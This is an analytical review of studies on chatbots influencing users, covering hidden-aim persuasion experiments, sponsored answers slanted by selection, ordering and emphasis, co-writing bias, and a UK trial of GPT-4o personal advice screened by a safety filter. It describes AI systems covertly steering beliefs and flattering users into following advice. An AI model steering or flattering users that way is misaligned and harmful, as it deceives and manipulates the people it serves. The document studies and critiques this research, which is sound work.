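The bottom row is the most relevant comparison here because it shows people who had a similar conversation with an ordinary assistant. Compared with them, the harmful instructions added about 6 points without personal details and 11 with them, but personal details made no statistically detectable difference to the effect of the hidden aims. Individual shifts varied far more than the averages, with a standard deviation of around 22 points, so many people moved a long way and many moved in the opposite direction.

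Ordinary GPT-4o, which had no instruction to steer people, didn't reliably steer them, which is mildly reassuring, though the test covered only these statements and one conversation. With personal details it had no measurable effect on average, and the 3.5-point shift without them was significant on one statistical test but not on another.

The prosocial figures are harder to trust. Shen and colleagues report an average shift of 5.83 across the four groups with a hidden aim, but the four group averages in the table have a mean of only 4.2 if the groups were about equal in size, as they seem to have been. Reversing the sign of the two prosocial averages gives 5.8. The most likely explanation is that the prosocial chatbots moved people slightly in the intended direction and one of the analyses has a sign error. Harmful aims would still have had a much larger effect, about 10 points compared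 with 1.6. Shen and colleagues suggest that people already agreed with much of the prosocial advice, so they had little room to move.

They also used four language models to predict each participant's shift from the transcript, the statement and the first rating. The correlation between predicted and actual shifts was between 0.38 and 0.46, so the predictions accounted for roughly 15% to 21% of the variation. The best model's typical error (the root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight) was 20 points, compared with about 22 for predicting that nobody would change. GPT-4o predicted too little change, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 predicted too much. Newer models may do better, but a transcript may not contain enough information to predict how its reader will react.

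### How a slanted answer gets past the reader

An answer can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a woman who wants to retrain as a bookkeeper asks a chatbot how to start, and a company that sells a £2,400 online course has paid to be recommended.

The first way to slant an answer is **selection**. The chatbot lists the £2,400 course, a similar one for £1,900 and the option of teaching herself from books, but leaves out the free evening course at her local college. She would notice the omission only if she already knew about the free course, and then she might not have asked the chatbot.

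The sponsored course is at the top of the list. Some course has to come first, so its position doesn't look like a recommendation. But if she is tired and it seems good enough, she may not compare it carefully with the second.

The chatbot then describes the sponsored course in four sentences, covering its tutors, its flexible hours and the jobs its students have found. It gives the books half a sentence, saying that they require discipline. A fact-checker would find no errors, but the emphasis lets her picture herself taking the course and not studying from the books.

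The tone is also confident. "The best route for someone in your position" sounds like a conclusion from her circumstances, and nothing in the wording shows that it was paid for. She then asks the chatbot to help her write to her husband about the cost. It drafts three paragraphs in favour of the course, and she sends them with a few words changed. By the time he replies, she is defending the decision as her own.

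She could read this answer twice and find nothing wrong with it. To notice the slant, she would have to compare it with the answer the same chatbot would have given without a sponsor, and no user sees both. Neither Tang and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues varied order, emphasis and tone separately, so how much each contributes is unknown. The steering may not need explicit psychological strategies. Shen and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2025) in which a hidden objective alone was nearly as effective as one backed by such strategies.

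### When the user adopts the text

Something like the draft to the husband really happened in the advertising trial. A teacher asked the chatbot for help with a cover letter, and it added a first-person passage about making classroom materials on platforms like Canva, a design service. The teacher noticed and complained. If the passage had stayed in, an employer would have read an advertisement as a fact about the applicant.

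Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested whether a slanted writing assistant changes what its users think. They asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue one side. Those participants' posts leaned toward the assistant's side, as judged by 500 independent raters, and so did their answers to an attitude survey afterwards.

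Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues extended this work in a study published in March 2026. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that they used slanted autocomplete suggestions on questions including standardised tests in schools, the death penalty and voting rights for felons. People's attitudes moved towards the slant. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did, and that the effect held across topics and political leanings. The researchers attribute this to people in effect writing the view themselves when they accept a suggestion. Psychologists have long known that arguing for a position can persuade the person making the argument.

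The researchers told some participants before they wrote that the assistant was biased and told others afterwards, but neither message prevented the shift. Even when people know about the bias, they can't correct for it without knowing what they would have written alone. Someone who has just used autocomplete to write an argument against the death penalty can't easily tell which part of their conviction came from the suggestions.

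Tang and colleagues found that labelled ads lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured attitudes to the subject itself, and those attitudes still shifted. A "Sponsored" label could therefore make someone trust a chatbot less while the answer still influences their decision, which would make the label less useful than the trust ratings suggest.

In the writing experiments, researchers deliberately biased the tools and measured opinions on public questions soon after the writing, so the results don't show that an ordinary assistant has a consistent slant on pensions or marriages. They do show that text a person accepts as their own can change that person's view, even after a warning. People ask chatbots to draft resignation letters and messages to estranged relatives as well as essays.

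### Wrong answers and the willingness to say "I don't know"

A user who doubts an answer can put off acting on it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) found that having AI advice available almost removes that hesitation. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong, so that relying on it could not be a sensible shortcut.

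The table gives the share of questions on which people declined to answer.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% |

In the first four experiments, people chose whether to ask for advice. In experiment 4, the advice appeared on the screen unrequested, as AI summaries do above search results, and the effect was just as large. Across the experiments, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2%, according to IBM Think. People with AI were also far more confident. In experiment 2, without money at stake, their average confidence was 76, compared with 30 for people working alone.

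When money was at stake, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering paid on average only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. The incentive made people with AI ask for advice a little less often, on 4.9 questions out of six instead of 5.4 in experiment 2 and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in experiment 3. Their accuracy rose from 10% to 17% and from 11% to 16%, though people working alone still did better. In experiments 3 and 4, they also declined to answer 6 percentage points more often. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the incentive's effect on declining, but it did not. Still, the incentive restored only a small part of the caution that the advice had removed.

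The researchers suggest that AI lowers the level of certainty people require before they commit. The confidence scores also fit a simpler explanation, that people keep the same standard but wrongly believe they have met it. Someone who is 74% sure of an answer is right to bet on it at those odds. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because telling people to be more careful would do little for someone who feels no doubt. The experiments do not settle which explanation is correct.

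They also cannot show how often this happens outside the laboratory. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash on some of the questions, all three failed on the hardest one but often got the others right. Answering more questions with the help of a model that is usually right would mostly be a gain. The result applies to cases where the model is wrong, and in those cases people gave up the useful habit of saying "I don't know". For example, a homebuyer who admits to not knowing whether they are covered for floods will probably read the policy.

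### Advice that people recognise and still follow

Participants in the film experiments knew their advice came from an AI but did not notice that it was wrong. In the advertising trial, many people saw the brand but did not realize that someone had arranged for it to be there. People missed different things in the two cases, so telling them about the influence may not solve the problem.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested the effect of openly given advice. In May 2023 they asked people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Participants first read advice for or against pushing the stranger, taken from real ChatGPT answers. Some were told that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others only that it came from a moral advisor. The analysis includes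 only the 1,269 people who could later identify both the advisor and the advice.

When ChatGPT gave reasons for pushing the stranger, 70% of readers agreed that it was right, compared with 27% when it gave reasons against. When Krügel and colleagues removed the reasons and left only the recommendation, the figures were 77% and 23%. The advice influenced readers with or without an argument, and about as much as advice attributed to a human moral advisor did. Yet readers who followed ChatGPT's advice rated it lower as a moral authority than those who followed the moral advisor rated theirs.

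The experiment had no group without advice, so it cannot show how many people's judgments each recommendation changed. Leaving out participants who had forgotten the advice may also have made the effect look larger. And a wrong answer to a philosophical puzzle about a stranger on a bridge has no consequences for the person giving it. Krügel and colleagues think people accept any advice that gets them out of a dilemma, which is at least plausible for someone deciding whether to leave a marriage.

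Better labels could help a user who doesn't realise that a company paid for a recommendation, but they wouldn't help someone who knows the advice comes from a chatbot and follows it because deciding alone is unpleasant. If harm surfaces much later, though, the second user can remember where the idea came from and tell someone.

### From a changed belief to a later harm

These experiments measured ratings, opinions or quiz answers within the session, and none tracked later harms such as debt, illness or a broken relationship. Most used systems that the researchers had built to mislead. Amieur, Roussillon and Goga note in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild* that the persuasive power of language models in real-world settings remains largely unexplored, despite many controlled studies.

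The number of decisions that a given change in belief alters depends on where people started. Suppose that people act once their agreement with a statement passes 50, and that agreement follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. If the average starts at 45, the 10-point shift from the PUPPET study raises the share who act from 40% to 60%. If it starts at 10, the share rises only from 2% to 7%. The same shift changes four times as many decisions among undecided people, who are presumably the ones who ask for advice.

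Even if the shift lasts until the user decides, the new choice may be no worse than the one it replaced. A sponsored calorie-counting app may be as good as any other, and some users will be healthier because they heard of it. The bookkeeper loses £2,400 only if she would otherwise have found the free course and done as well on it.

If she does lose the money, she will answer no when surveyed about whether a chatbot has ever harmed her. A language model given her transcript may not do much better at identifying the harm, because the four models predicted belief change poorly in conversations that often had a hidden aim. The company that took the payment knows about the instruction and could look up which users received it.

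## The British trial of what people do with a chatbot's personal advice

In July 2025, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, had people talk to GPT-4o about a personal problem. Two to three weeks later, a longer follow-up than in the studies of slanted answers, they asked people whether they had acted on the advice and how they were feeling. Most said they had acted on the advice, but on average the group felt neither better nor worse than people who had talked to the chatbot about a hobby.

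### How the trial worked

The 2,302 participants were adults in the United Kingdom, recruited through Prolific, an online panel that pays people to take part in research. The sample broadly matched the national census. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions on that subject, such as whether they often felt tired or were overdue for promotion. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation.

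Eight groups discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o, each with a different version of its instructions. The versions differed in three ways, each with two options. Half had a long safety prompt, which told GPT-4o to give only evidence-based advice, check for reasons why it might not suit the user, and refer people to experts where necessary. Half told it to give specific, actionable steps, while the rest let it offer any kind of advice, as a good friend would. All versions contained the problem the participant wanted to discuss, and half also contained personal information about the participant, including demographic details and questionnaire answers.

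The ninth group, the control, had 256 people. They talked about a hobby or interest with GPT-4o, which had no instructions to advise them.

The researchers told participants to treat the advice with caution. They raised the pay from £12 an hour to £18 for the follow-up, and 2,190 people (95%) came back. The dropout rate was similar in every group, so it is unlikely that the results look harmless only because the people who were harmed had left.

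### What people meant when they said they followed the advice

At follow-up, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group.

GPT-4o gave about 0.4 pieces of advice per exchange even in the hobby conversations, which may explain why most of that group followed advice. The autograder counted phrases such as "you might enjoy" as advice, so recommending a board game would qualify. The paper's other figures imply at least ten replies per conversation, which would mean about four suggestions in a hobby chat. A man who talked about baking and later tried the flour GPT-4o mentioned could truthfully say he had followed its advice.

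We cannot tell from either percentage how many people acted because of the chatbot. For example, a woman who sleeps badly might already have decided to give up coffee after lunch when GPT-4o suggests it. If she then gives it up, she may report following the advice. To measure the advice's effect, the researchers would have needed a comparison group with similar problems but no advice, and they would have had to ask both groups what they had done about those problems. The hobby group cannot serve as that comparison because its members reported on advice about hobbies.

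The answers are also self-reports. Some people may have said yes to please the researchers, and others may have misremembered a short chat from weeks before. If these errors were equally common in all groups, they would inflate both percentages without creating the gap. But people may feel more pressure to say they have done something about their health than that they have tried a new board game, which could explain part of the gap.

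By topic, 73.0% of people followed advice on health, 70.5% on relationships and 64.8% on careers. All three figures are below the overall 75.6%, so the topic analysis probably used a different denominator. It may have counted people who remembered no advice as not having followed any.

### High-stakes advice

People were not detectably more cautious when the stakes were higher. For each conversation, an autograder picked out the most important suggestion and rated how consequential it was, how hard to reverse and how long it would take to carry out. Luettgau and colleagues combined these ratings into a stakes score. Even in the two highest bands of that score, more than 60% of people reported following the advice. People were most likely to follow it when their problem was of middling severity, but 62% of those with the most severe problems still did.

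This is the paper's most worrying result, but the evidence for it is weaker than it seems. Most participants brought relatively low-stakes issues, and very few conversations fell in the top band. The autograder also rated only one suggestion from each conversation, while participants reported whether they had followed the advice as a whole. If GPT-4o told a man to confront his manager and to go for a walk at lunchtime, he might have answered yes after only taking the walks.

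### What personal information changed

Personal information was the only one of the three variations that detectably affected how many people followed the advice. The share was 77.7% with it and 73.6% without it. The 95% range for the difference is 0.2 to 8 percentage points, so the true effect could be negligible or about twice the estimate. Versions with personal information did not give more advice per reply, but their suggestions may have fitted people's lives better.

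Luettgau and colleagues suggest that the effect could be larger in everyday use, since a commercial assistant may draw on hundreds of past conversations, while theirs had only a questionnaire. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. In the PUPPET study of hidden aims, personal details made no detectable difference to how far GPT-4o moved people's beliefs. The two results are compatible, because a chatbot that has been told a nurse works nights can suggest a bedtime she can keep, but that detail may not help it change her mind. She is more likely to follow advice that fits her circumstances, which increases the benefit if the advice is right and the harm if it is wrong.

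Younger people, religious believers and experienced chatbot users were also more likely to follow the advice, as were people who had found it surprising. Overall sycophancy had no clear link with following advice, but some of its components did: people were more likely to follow advice when GPT-4o flattered them or seemed to seek their approval. The researchers did not randomly assign any of these factors, so the links may not be causal. For example, someone eager to change may attract praise from the chatbot and would also be more likely to act.

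### Average well-being

Participants completed questionnaires before the conversation, immediately afterwards and at the follow-up. The questions covered mood, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms, work and social life, and the researchers combined the answers into a single well-being score. One unit on this score is roughly one standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary between people.

Immediately after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 units lower on well-being than the hobby group. At follow-up the gap was 0.02 (95% range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher), which is not a detectable difference. The researchers write in the abstract that advice "temporarily reduced well-being", but this is relative to the hobby group. In the discussion, they describe both kinds of conversation as lifting well-being temporarily, with a larger lift from the hobby chats. Both groups then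 returned to roughly where they had started.

Personal information seemed to help slightly here too. At follow-up, people whose adviser had it scored 0.05 units higher than those whose adviser did not, but no higher than the hobby group.

People who followed the advice had improved by 0.11 units more at follow-up than those who did not. In the hobby group, the difference was 0.17 units. Because the difference was at least as large for hobby tips, much of it may come from the people rather than the advice. People with the energy to try a suggestion may already have been improving.

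In the trial, 20 minutes of conversation about a personal problem did no more for average well-being, two to three weeks later, than 20 minutes about a hobby. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* uses this trial to argue that following a chatbot's advice is unlikely to improve your life. The trial doesn't quite test that, because the researchers assigned people only a subject of conversation, and participants decided whether to follow the advice. There was also no group that had no conversation.

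The average is precise enough to show that a large general decline is very unlikely, but not to reveal rare harm. If one person in 100 had dropped by two units, the average would have fallen by 0.02 units, which is the gap the researchers found and could not distinguish from zero.

### How much individual harm the trial could have missed

Luettgau and colleagues therefore also counted the individuals who got worse. They used two questionnaires, the PHQ-2 for depression and the GAD-2 for anxiety. Each has two questions and is scored from 0 to 6, and a score of 3 or more suggests a clinical problem. They counted people whose score went from below 3 to 3 or above, and people whose score rose by at least 2 points. In every group, about 6% to 8% of participants worsened by these measures.

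The hobby group had similar rates, so a chatbot did not necessarily harm these people. Moods change over three weeks, and with only two questions, a slightly different answer to each is enough to add 2 points. The chatbot's contribution would be any increase above the hobby group's rates.

The researchers did no formal calculation of how large an increase they could detect, but their group sizes make it possible to estimate one. Let p₀ be the rate of deterioration in the hobby group and p₁ the rate in the advice groups, with n₀ and n₁ people at follow-up. The smallest increase that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting, using the usual 5% significance level, is approximately

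p₁ - p₀ = 2.8 × √[p₀(1 - p₀)/n₀ + p₁(1 - p₁)/n₁]

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection (the power). With 95% of each group returning, n₀ is about 243 and n₁ about 1,947. If 7% of the hobby group worsened, the equation balances when p₁ is about 12%:

2.8 × √[(0.07 × 0.93)/243 + (0.12 × 0.88)/1,947] = 0.05

The trial had a good chance of detecting an effect only if the advice raised the rate from 7% to at least 12%. That increase of five percentage points is about 97 more people among the 1,947. The increase needed would be 4.7 points if the background rate were 6%, and 5.3 points if it were 8%.

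The limit is so high mainly because the hobby group is small. At a rate of 7%, about 17 of its 243 members would worsen, but chance could easily make the number 13 or 21. Adding more people to the advice groups would barely have lowered the limit, as the table shows.

| People at follow-up | Smallest detectable increase from 7% |
|---|---|
| 243 hobby, 1,947 advice (the actual trial) | 5.0 points |
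| 243 hobby, unlimited advice | 4.6 points |
| 1,095 in each | 3.4 points |

An equal split would have made it easier to detect harm but harder to compare the eight versions of the adviser, which was also a purpose of the trial. The 5-point limit may even be too low, because the researchers looked for differences in deterioration by comparing a model with a separate rate for each of the nine groups against a model with one rate for everybody. Splitting the advice groups into eight leaves less data for each rate than pooling them.

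If the true increase had been one percentage point, the trial would have had about a one in ten chance of detecting it. Among the 240 million ChatGPT users who may regularly ask for personal advice, an increase that small would still amount to 2.4 million people. There is no evidence of such an increase, but the trial cannot rule it out.

### The filter between GPT-4o and the participants

A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, checked each of GPT-4o's replies for harmful advice before participants saw it. If Llama flagged a reply, GPT-4o had to write another.

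After the study, the researchers reviewed the flagged replies by hand and judged that 0.09% of all replies contained potentially harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants, or just under 1%, would have seen at least one of these replies. The long safety prompt did not detectably reduce the number of such replies.

The 0.09% is probably an underestimate because the researchers reviewed only what the checker flagged, not anything it missed. They had trained the checker on about 6,300 invented examples that professionals had rated from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful). It correctly classified 96% of test examples as safe or harmful, but the test excluded examples rated 2, which are the hardest to classify. The professionals also often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.35 on medical advice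 and only 0.11 on mental health.

Luettgau and colleagues warn that their results don't show AI advice to be generally safe, partly because ordinary chatbots lack this filter. The filter flagged so few replies that removing them could hardly have changed the average well-being score. But removing them could have prevented rare harms, since they were the replies most likely to cause harm.

### Reassurance or an early warning

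The trial is reassuring about the typical person who asks a chatbot about an everyday problem. If one such conversation commonly made people miserable within three weeks, the average score would almost certainly have shown it.

The trial offers little reassurance about the slower harms described earlier. The woman who stopped paying into her pension would have reported following the advice, and she might have felt slightly better because she had more cash. The man with the wrong idea about flood insurance would have had nothing to report yet. Someone who had just replaced salt with sodium bromide might have reported poor sleep or tiredness, which the questionnaires covered, but one person's answers would not have visibly changed the results.

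The questionnaires recorded how people felt, but not their debts, missed medical tests or changes in savings. Feelings can be a poor guide to those outcomes, since someone who leaves a job may be happier for a month but have less money for years.

The 75.6% is better evidence that people are willing to act on what a chatbot tells them than that doing so will hurt them later. It does suggest that many people would try bad personal advice if a chatbot gave it, but the figure would be just as high for good advice, and following good advice is usually why people ask. Harm depends on how often the advice is wrong, which the trial estimates only roughly, and on what would have happened otherwise, about which it provides almost no evidence.

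### Other users and newer models

The trial may overstate or understate the effects of chatbot advice on real users, who differ from its participants. The researchers prompted participants to find a problem to discuss, while people who seek advice on their own already have one. Urgency might make them more likely to act on the advice, or more likely to check it with someone else. The sample also represented the general population, not psychiatric patients or people in crisis, who may be more vulnerable. Each participant had only one conversation, so the trial did not test the effects of repeated advice.

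The trial also used an old model, the version of GPT-4o released in May 2024. According to ぱふぅ家のホームページ's *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), an article on a Japanese website, the researchers have since enlarged the trial to 6,474 people and added two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3 Pro. In the revised paper of August 2026, between 75% and 79% of people in the advice groups reported following the advice, compared with 55.4% in the hobby group. The researchers again found no lasting benefit to well-being from any of the three models, compared with talking about hobbies.

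The rate of potentially harmful replies was higher in the enlarged trial, at 0.33%. ぱふぅ家のホームページ reports that 73 people, or 1.13%, would have seen at least one such reply without the filter. If the hobby group still made up a ninth of the sample and 95% of people returned, the smallest increase in deterioration the trial could detect would fall from 5 percentage points to about 3.

Newer models do not necessarily give better advice. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, to judge replies to Reddit posts about self-discipline. The raters did not know which replies came from a model, and they preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, where GPT-5 did slightly better. They also ranked both models above the most popular human replies, by a wider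 margin when they considered long-term benefit. But they were predicting that benefit from the text, and nobody checked how the posters were doing a year later.

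## Whether influence fades, lasts or builds up

The British trial recorded what people had done and how they felt, but not whether they still agreed with what GPT-4o had told them. Other researchers have measured this by asking people to rate the same statement before a conversation, right after it, and weeks or months later. Depending on the study, between a seventh and all of the immediate change in ratings remained at the later check. Far fewer studies have followed people through a series of conversations, although many users return to a chatbot repeatedly.

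### Bias that stays when the AI has gone

Early evidence that an AI's influence can continue after its advice stops came from a task that involved no conversation. Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI* describes three experiments that Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute published in 2023, each with about 200 non-experts. Participants judged whether images of two-coloured dots, presented as tissue samples, showed an invented disease. A sample had the disease if one particular colour outnumbered the other. Some participants also saw verdicts that they believed came from an AI system. These were usually right, but where the colours were almost evenly balanced, Vicente and Matute made them wrong, giving one group false alarms and another missed cases.

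Participants then judged new images without the AI's verdicts and kept making the AI's kind of mistake, even though the control groups found the task easy without help. In one of the experiments, 80% of participants had noticed that the AI made errors.

The influence carried over from one set of images to the next, a much shorter period than months. The verdicts may also have taught people where to draw the line in close cases, which a beginner could reasonably learn from a system that was usually right. Joseph Kvedar, a Harvard dermatologist, cautions that the results have very limited implications for doctors because the experiments involved neither medical professionals nor approved diagnostic software.

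*Role Reversals*, in Communications of the ACM, reports a different kind of carry-over that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found in a bargaining game. People who thought their choices would help train an AI were more likely to turn down an unfair payout, even when refusing cost them money. They kept doing so later, when no AI was involved. No AI had advised them, so they seem to have taught themselves the habit. The study doesn't replicate the dot experiments, but it makes it less likely that carry-over occurs only when people judge dots.

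### A chatbot that argued about right and wrong

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, reported an influence that grew after the conversation ended. They recruited 54 people at the University of Hong Kong and analysed data from 53, whose average age was 23. Each participant read short descriptions of eight events, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler. Participants rated each event from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the event again.

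For four of the events, the chatbot discussed the event and had hidden instructions to change the participant's rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and for one of the two at random if it was exactly 5. For the other four events, a neutral chatbot talked about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 people rated all eight events again.

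| Average immorality rating | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chatbot (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Only 26 people appear in the middle row because the rest had never rated an event low enough. The researchers report changes of 0.74 to 1.58 standard deviations (Cohen's d) straight after the conversation and 1.04 to 2.07 two weeks later, though their main text gives the highest figure as 2.27. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large.

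Teng and colleagues also combined both directions in one index, the movement towards the chatbot's side divided by the first rating. It averaged 0.087 straight after the conversation and 0.158 two weeks later. For the neutral chatbot, the averages were -0.020 and 0.030. Subtracting the neutral averages leaves differences of 0.107 and 0.128, so the difference at two weeks was 120% of the initial one.

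### Why the growth is doubtful

The study had too few people to measure those two numbers precisely enough to show growth. The test results imply a 95% range of about 0.05 to 0.17 for the immediate gap and 0.004 to 0.25 for the later one, so the influence could have doubled or almost vanished. Teng and colleagues found no significant difference in either direction between the ratings straight after the conversation and those two weeks later.

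Ratings in the leniency condition dropped by 0.50 points at first and 0.67 points by the follow-up. Ratings of neutral events, which the chatbot had never mentioned, also dropped, by 0.03 and 0.20 points. Subtracting this drift leaves an effect of 0.47 points both times, so the effect did not grow.

Even this may be an overestimate. People who give an unusually high rating tend to give a less extreme one next time, because part of the first rating was chance. This is regression to the mean, and here it would look like persuasion, since the chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle. Teng and colleagues checked for it by separately examining neutral events that people had first rated above 5. Those ratings did not move straight after the chat, so regression doesn't explain the immediate effect. Over the next two weeks they fell on their own, while the ratings that the chatbot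 had already lowered stayed roughly the same. The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But it also means the gap between persuaded ratings and comparable unpersuaded ones narrowed, as it would if the effect were fading.

Several other explanations are possible. A participant who rates an event, discusses it with a chatbot and then rates it again can probably guess what the experiment is about, and may give the answer they think is expected. Two weeks later, the same person may remember the second rating and repeat it to be consistent. And because the neutral chatbot never discussed the events, the experiment can't separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of thinking about the manager's motives for five minutes. A third chatbot that discussed the same events without taking a side would have helped separate the two.

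Teng and colleagues state in their abstract that participants remained unaware of the persuasive intent. They inferred this because participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Equal ratings are weak evidence of unawareness, since someone could easily notice that a chatbot was pushing a view and still like it as much as one that talked about cats. The researchers could have asked participants directly at the end whether they thought the chatbot had been trying to change their minds.

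Participants also rated how much punishment the person in each event deserved, which is a little closer to a decision. In this small study, the moral chatbot shifted these ratings at first, but two weeks later the combined index no longer differed detectably between the moral and neutral chatbots. The difference had fallen from 0.099 to 0.033, or 33% of its initial size.

### Political opinions and conspiracy beliefs months later

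Studies of political persuasion are much larger and show a clear decline in influence over time. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and human persuaders argue for British policy positions in typed conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included members of an online panel, world-class competitive debaters and professional canvassers. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and a control group talked to a chatbot about a non-political topic.

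In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 of the participants rated the same positions again. The AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers estimate that 14% of it persisted. The 95% range for the remaining effect is 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the share that persisted could be as low as 3% or as high as 26%. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers registered a plan in advance for the main experiments but not for this follow-up.

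An average of 1.9 points could mean that nearly everyone kept a little of the argument's effect, or that one person in seven kept all of it and the others kept none. For long-delayed harm, the second is worse, because someone who still holds the full belief is more likely to act on it.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If the effect had kept shrinking at that rate each month, about 0.01% would remain after ten months. The 14% measured at ten months in the later study suggests that people lose much of the influence quickly and the rest slowly. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is rough.

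Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested whether counterevidence tailored to the individual could weaken conspiracy beliefs. After talking to a chatbot, people believed their chosen theory about 20% less, and Costello and colleagues report that the effect remained two months later. The original paper described the effect as undiminished, but the summary accompanying their later correction to the data says only that it remained.

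| What people rated | Study | Delay | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How immoral an event was (leniency) | Teng and colleagues | 2 weeks | 100% after subtracting drift, 134% before |
| How much punishment someone deserved | Teng and colleagues | 2 weeks | 33% |
| Political positions, argued by GPT-4o | *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| A conspiracy theory | Costello and colleagues | 2 months | Near 100% in the original account |
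| Political positions, argued by AI | Hackenburg and colleagues | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Political positions, argued by people | Hackenburg and colleagues | 5 to 10 months | 5% |

Changes in conspiracy beliefs lasted better over two months than changes in political opinions did over one, so time alone can't account for the pattern. What happens after the conversation may matter more. A person whose view on immigration has shifted will soon hear the other side from the news, friends and politicians, and old loyalties also make the earlier view easier to return to. Someone who has learned that a particular claim about the moon landing is false may never hear a good argument for believing it again. Over the following two weeks, the participants in Hong Kong probably didn't hear anyone defend the manager who promoted his relative.

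None of these studies varied how much opposition people met afterwards, so this is a guess. If it is right, the effects of personal advice may last longer than those of political persuasion, because few people hear opposing arguments about decisions such as their pension contributions.

Teng and colleagues suggest that chatbots may influence people for longer than other people do, citing earlier work in which conformity to other people's opinions wore off within about three days. In the political experiments, which compared the two directly, the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did, but most of both effects disappeared. Hackenburg and colleagues had some reason to expect the AI's influence to fade faster, because its long, rapid replies left people little time to question them, but they did not find that it did.

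### What two measurements can show

Suppose a conversation moves someone's opinion by 10 points, and two weeks later the shift is 8 points. Then 80% of the shift has persisted, but at least three different curves fit those two measurements.

The shift in opinion may decay steadily, losing a fifth of what remains every two weeks. Half of it would be gone after about six weeks, and nothing measurable would be left after a year. Or the shift could drop to 8 in the first two days and still be 8 a year later. It could also shrink to 5 in the first week and then grow as the person reads more on the subject, tells friends about the new view and begins to act on it, perhaps reaching 15 by the end of the year.

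Two measurements are therefore consistent with forecasts of 0, 8 and 15. If the sample is large enough, they can show that some influence survived to the second date and roughly how much, but they can't show what happened in between or what comes next. A third measurement would distinguish steady decay from a plateau, so one study that measures influence at two weeks, two months and a year would be far more informative than three studies on different topics with one follow-up each.

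None of these curves describes the harm itself. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether an AI model could persuade people to donate to Save the Children. Participants who talked to it gave away 21 pence more of a £1 bonus, on average, than those who had an unrelated chat. About four and a half months later, participants received a new bonus, and the researchers detected no effect on how much they gave. The influence had disappeared or become too small to detect, but the money already donated was still gone. Likewise, the financial loss from leaving a pension scheme remains after the influence fades, and it is much larger.

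### How repeated conversations could add up

A fading influence can still accumulate if the next conversation comes before the last one has worn off. Let s be the shift that each conversation causes, and p the share of any earlier shift that survives until the next one. Just after conversation number n, the total shift is

s × (1 - pⁿ) / (1 - p)

and in the long run it approaches s / (1 - p). This is the arithmetic of the bromide case again, with opinions instead of salt.

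If each conversation shifts a person's view by 10 points and 40% of that shift remains after a month, someone who has one conversation a month will be 10 points from their starting view after the first, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third. The total will level off just below 17. With one conversation a week and the same steady rate of forgetting, about 80% of the shift remains from one conversation to the next, and the total levels off near 49 points. The person who talks weekly ends up with about three times the shift, even though each conversation is equally persuasive.

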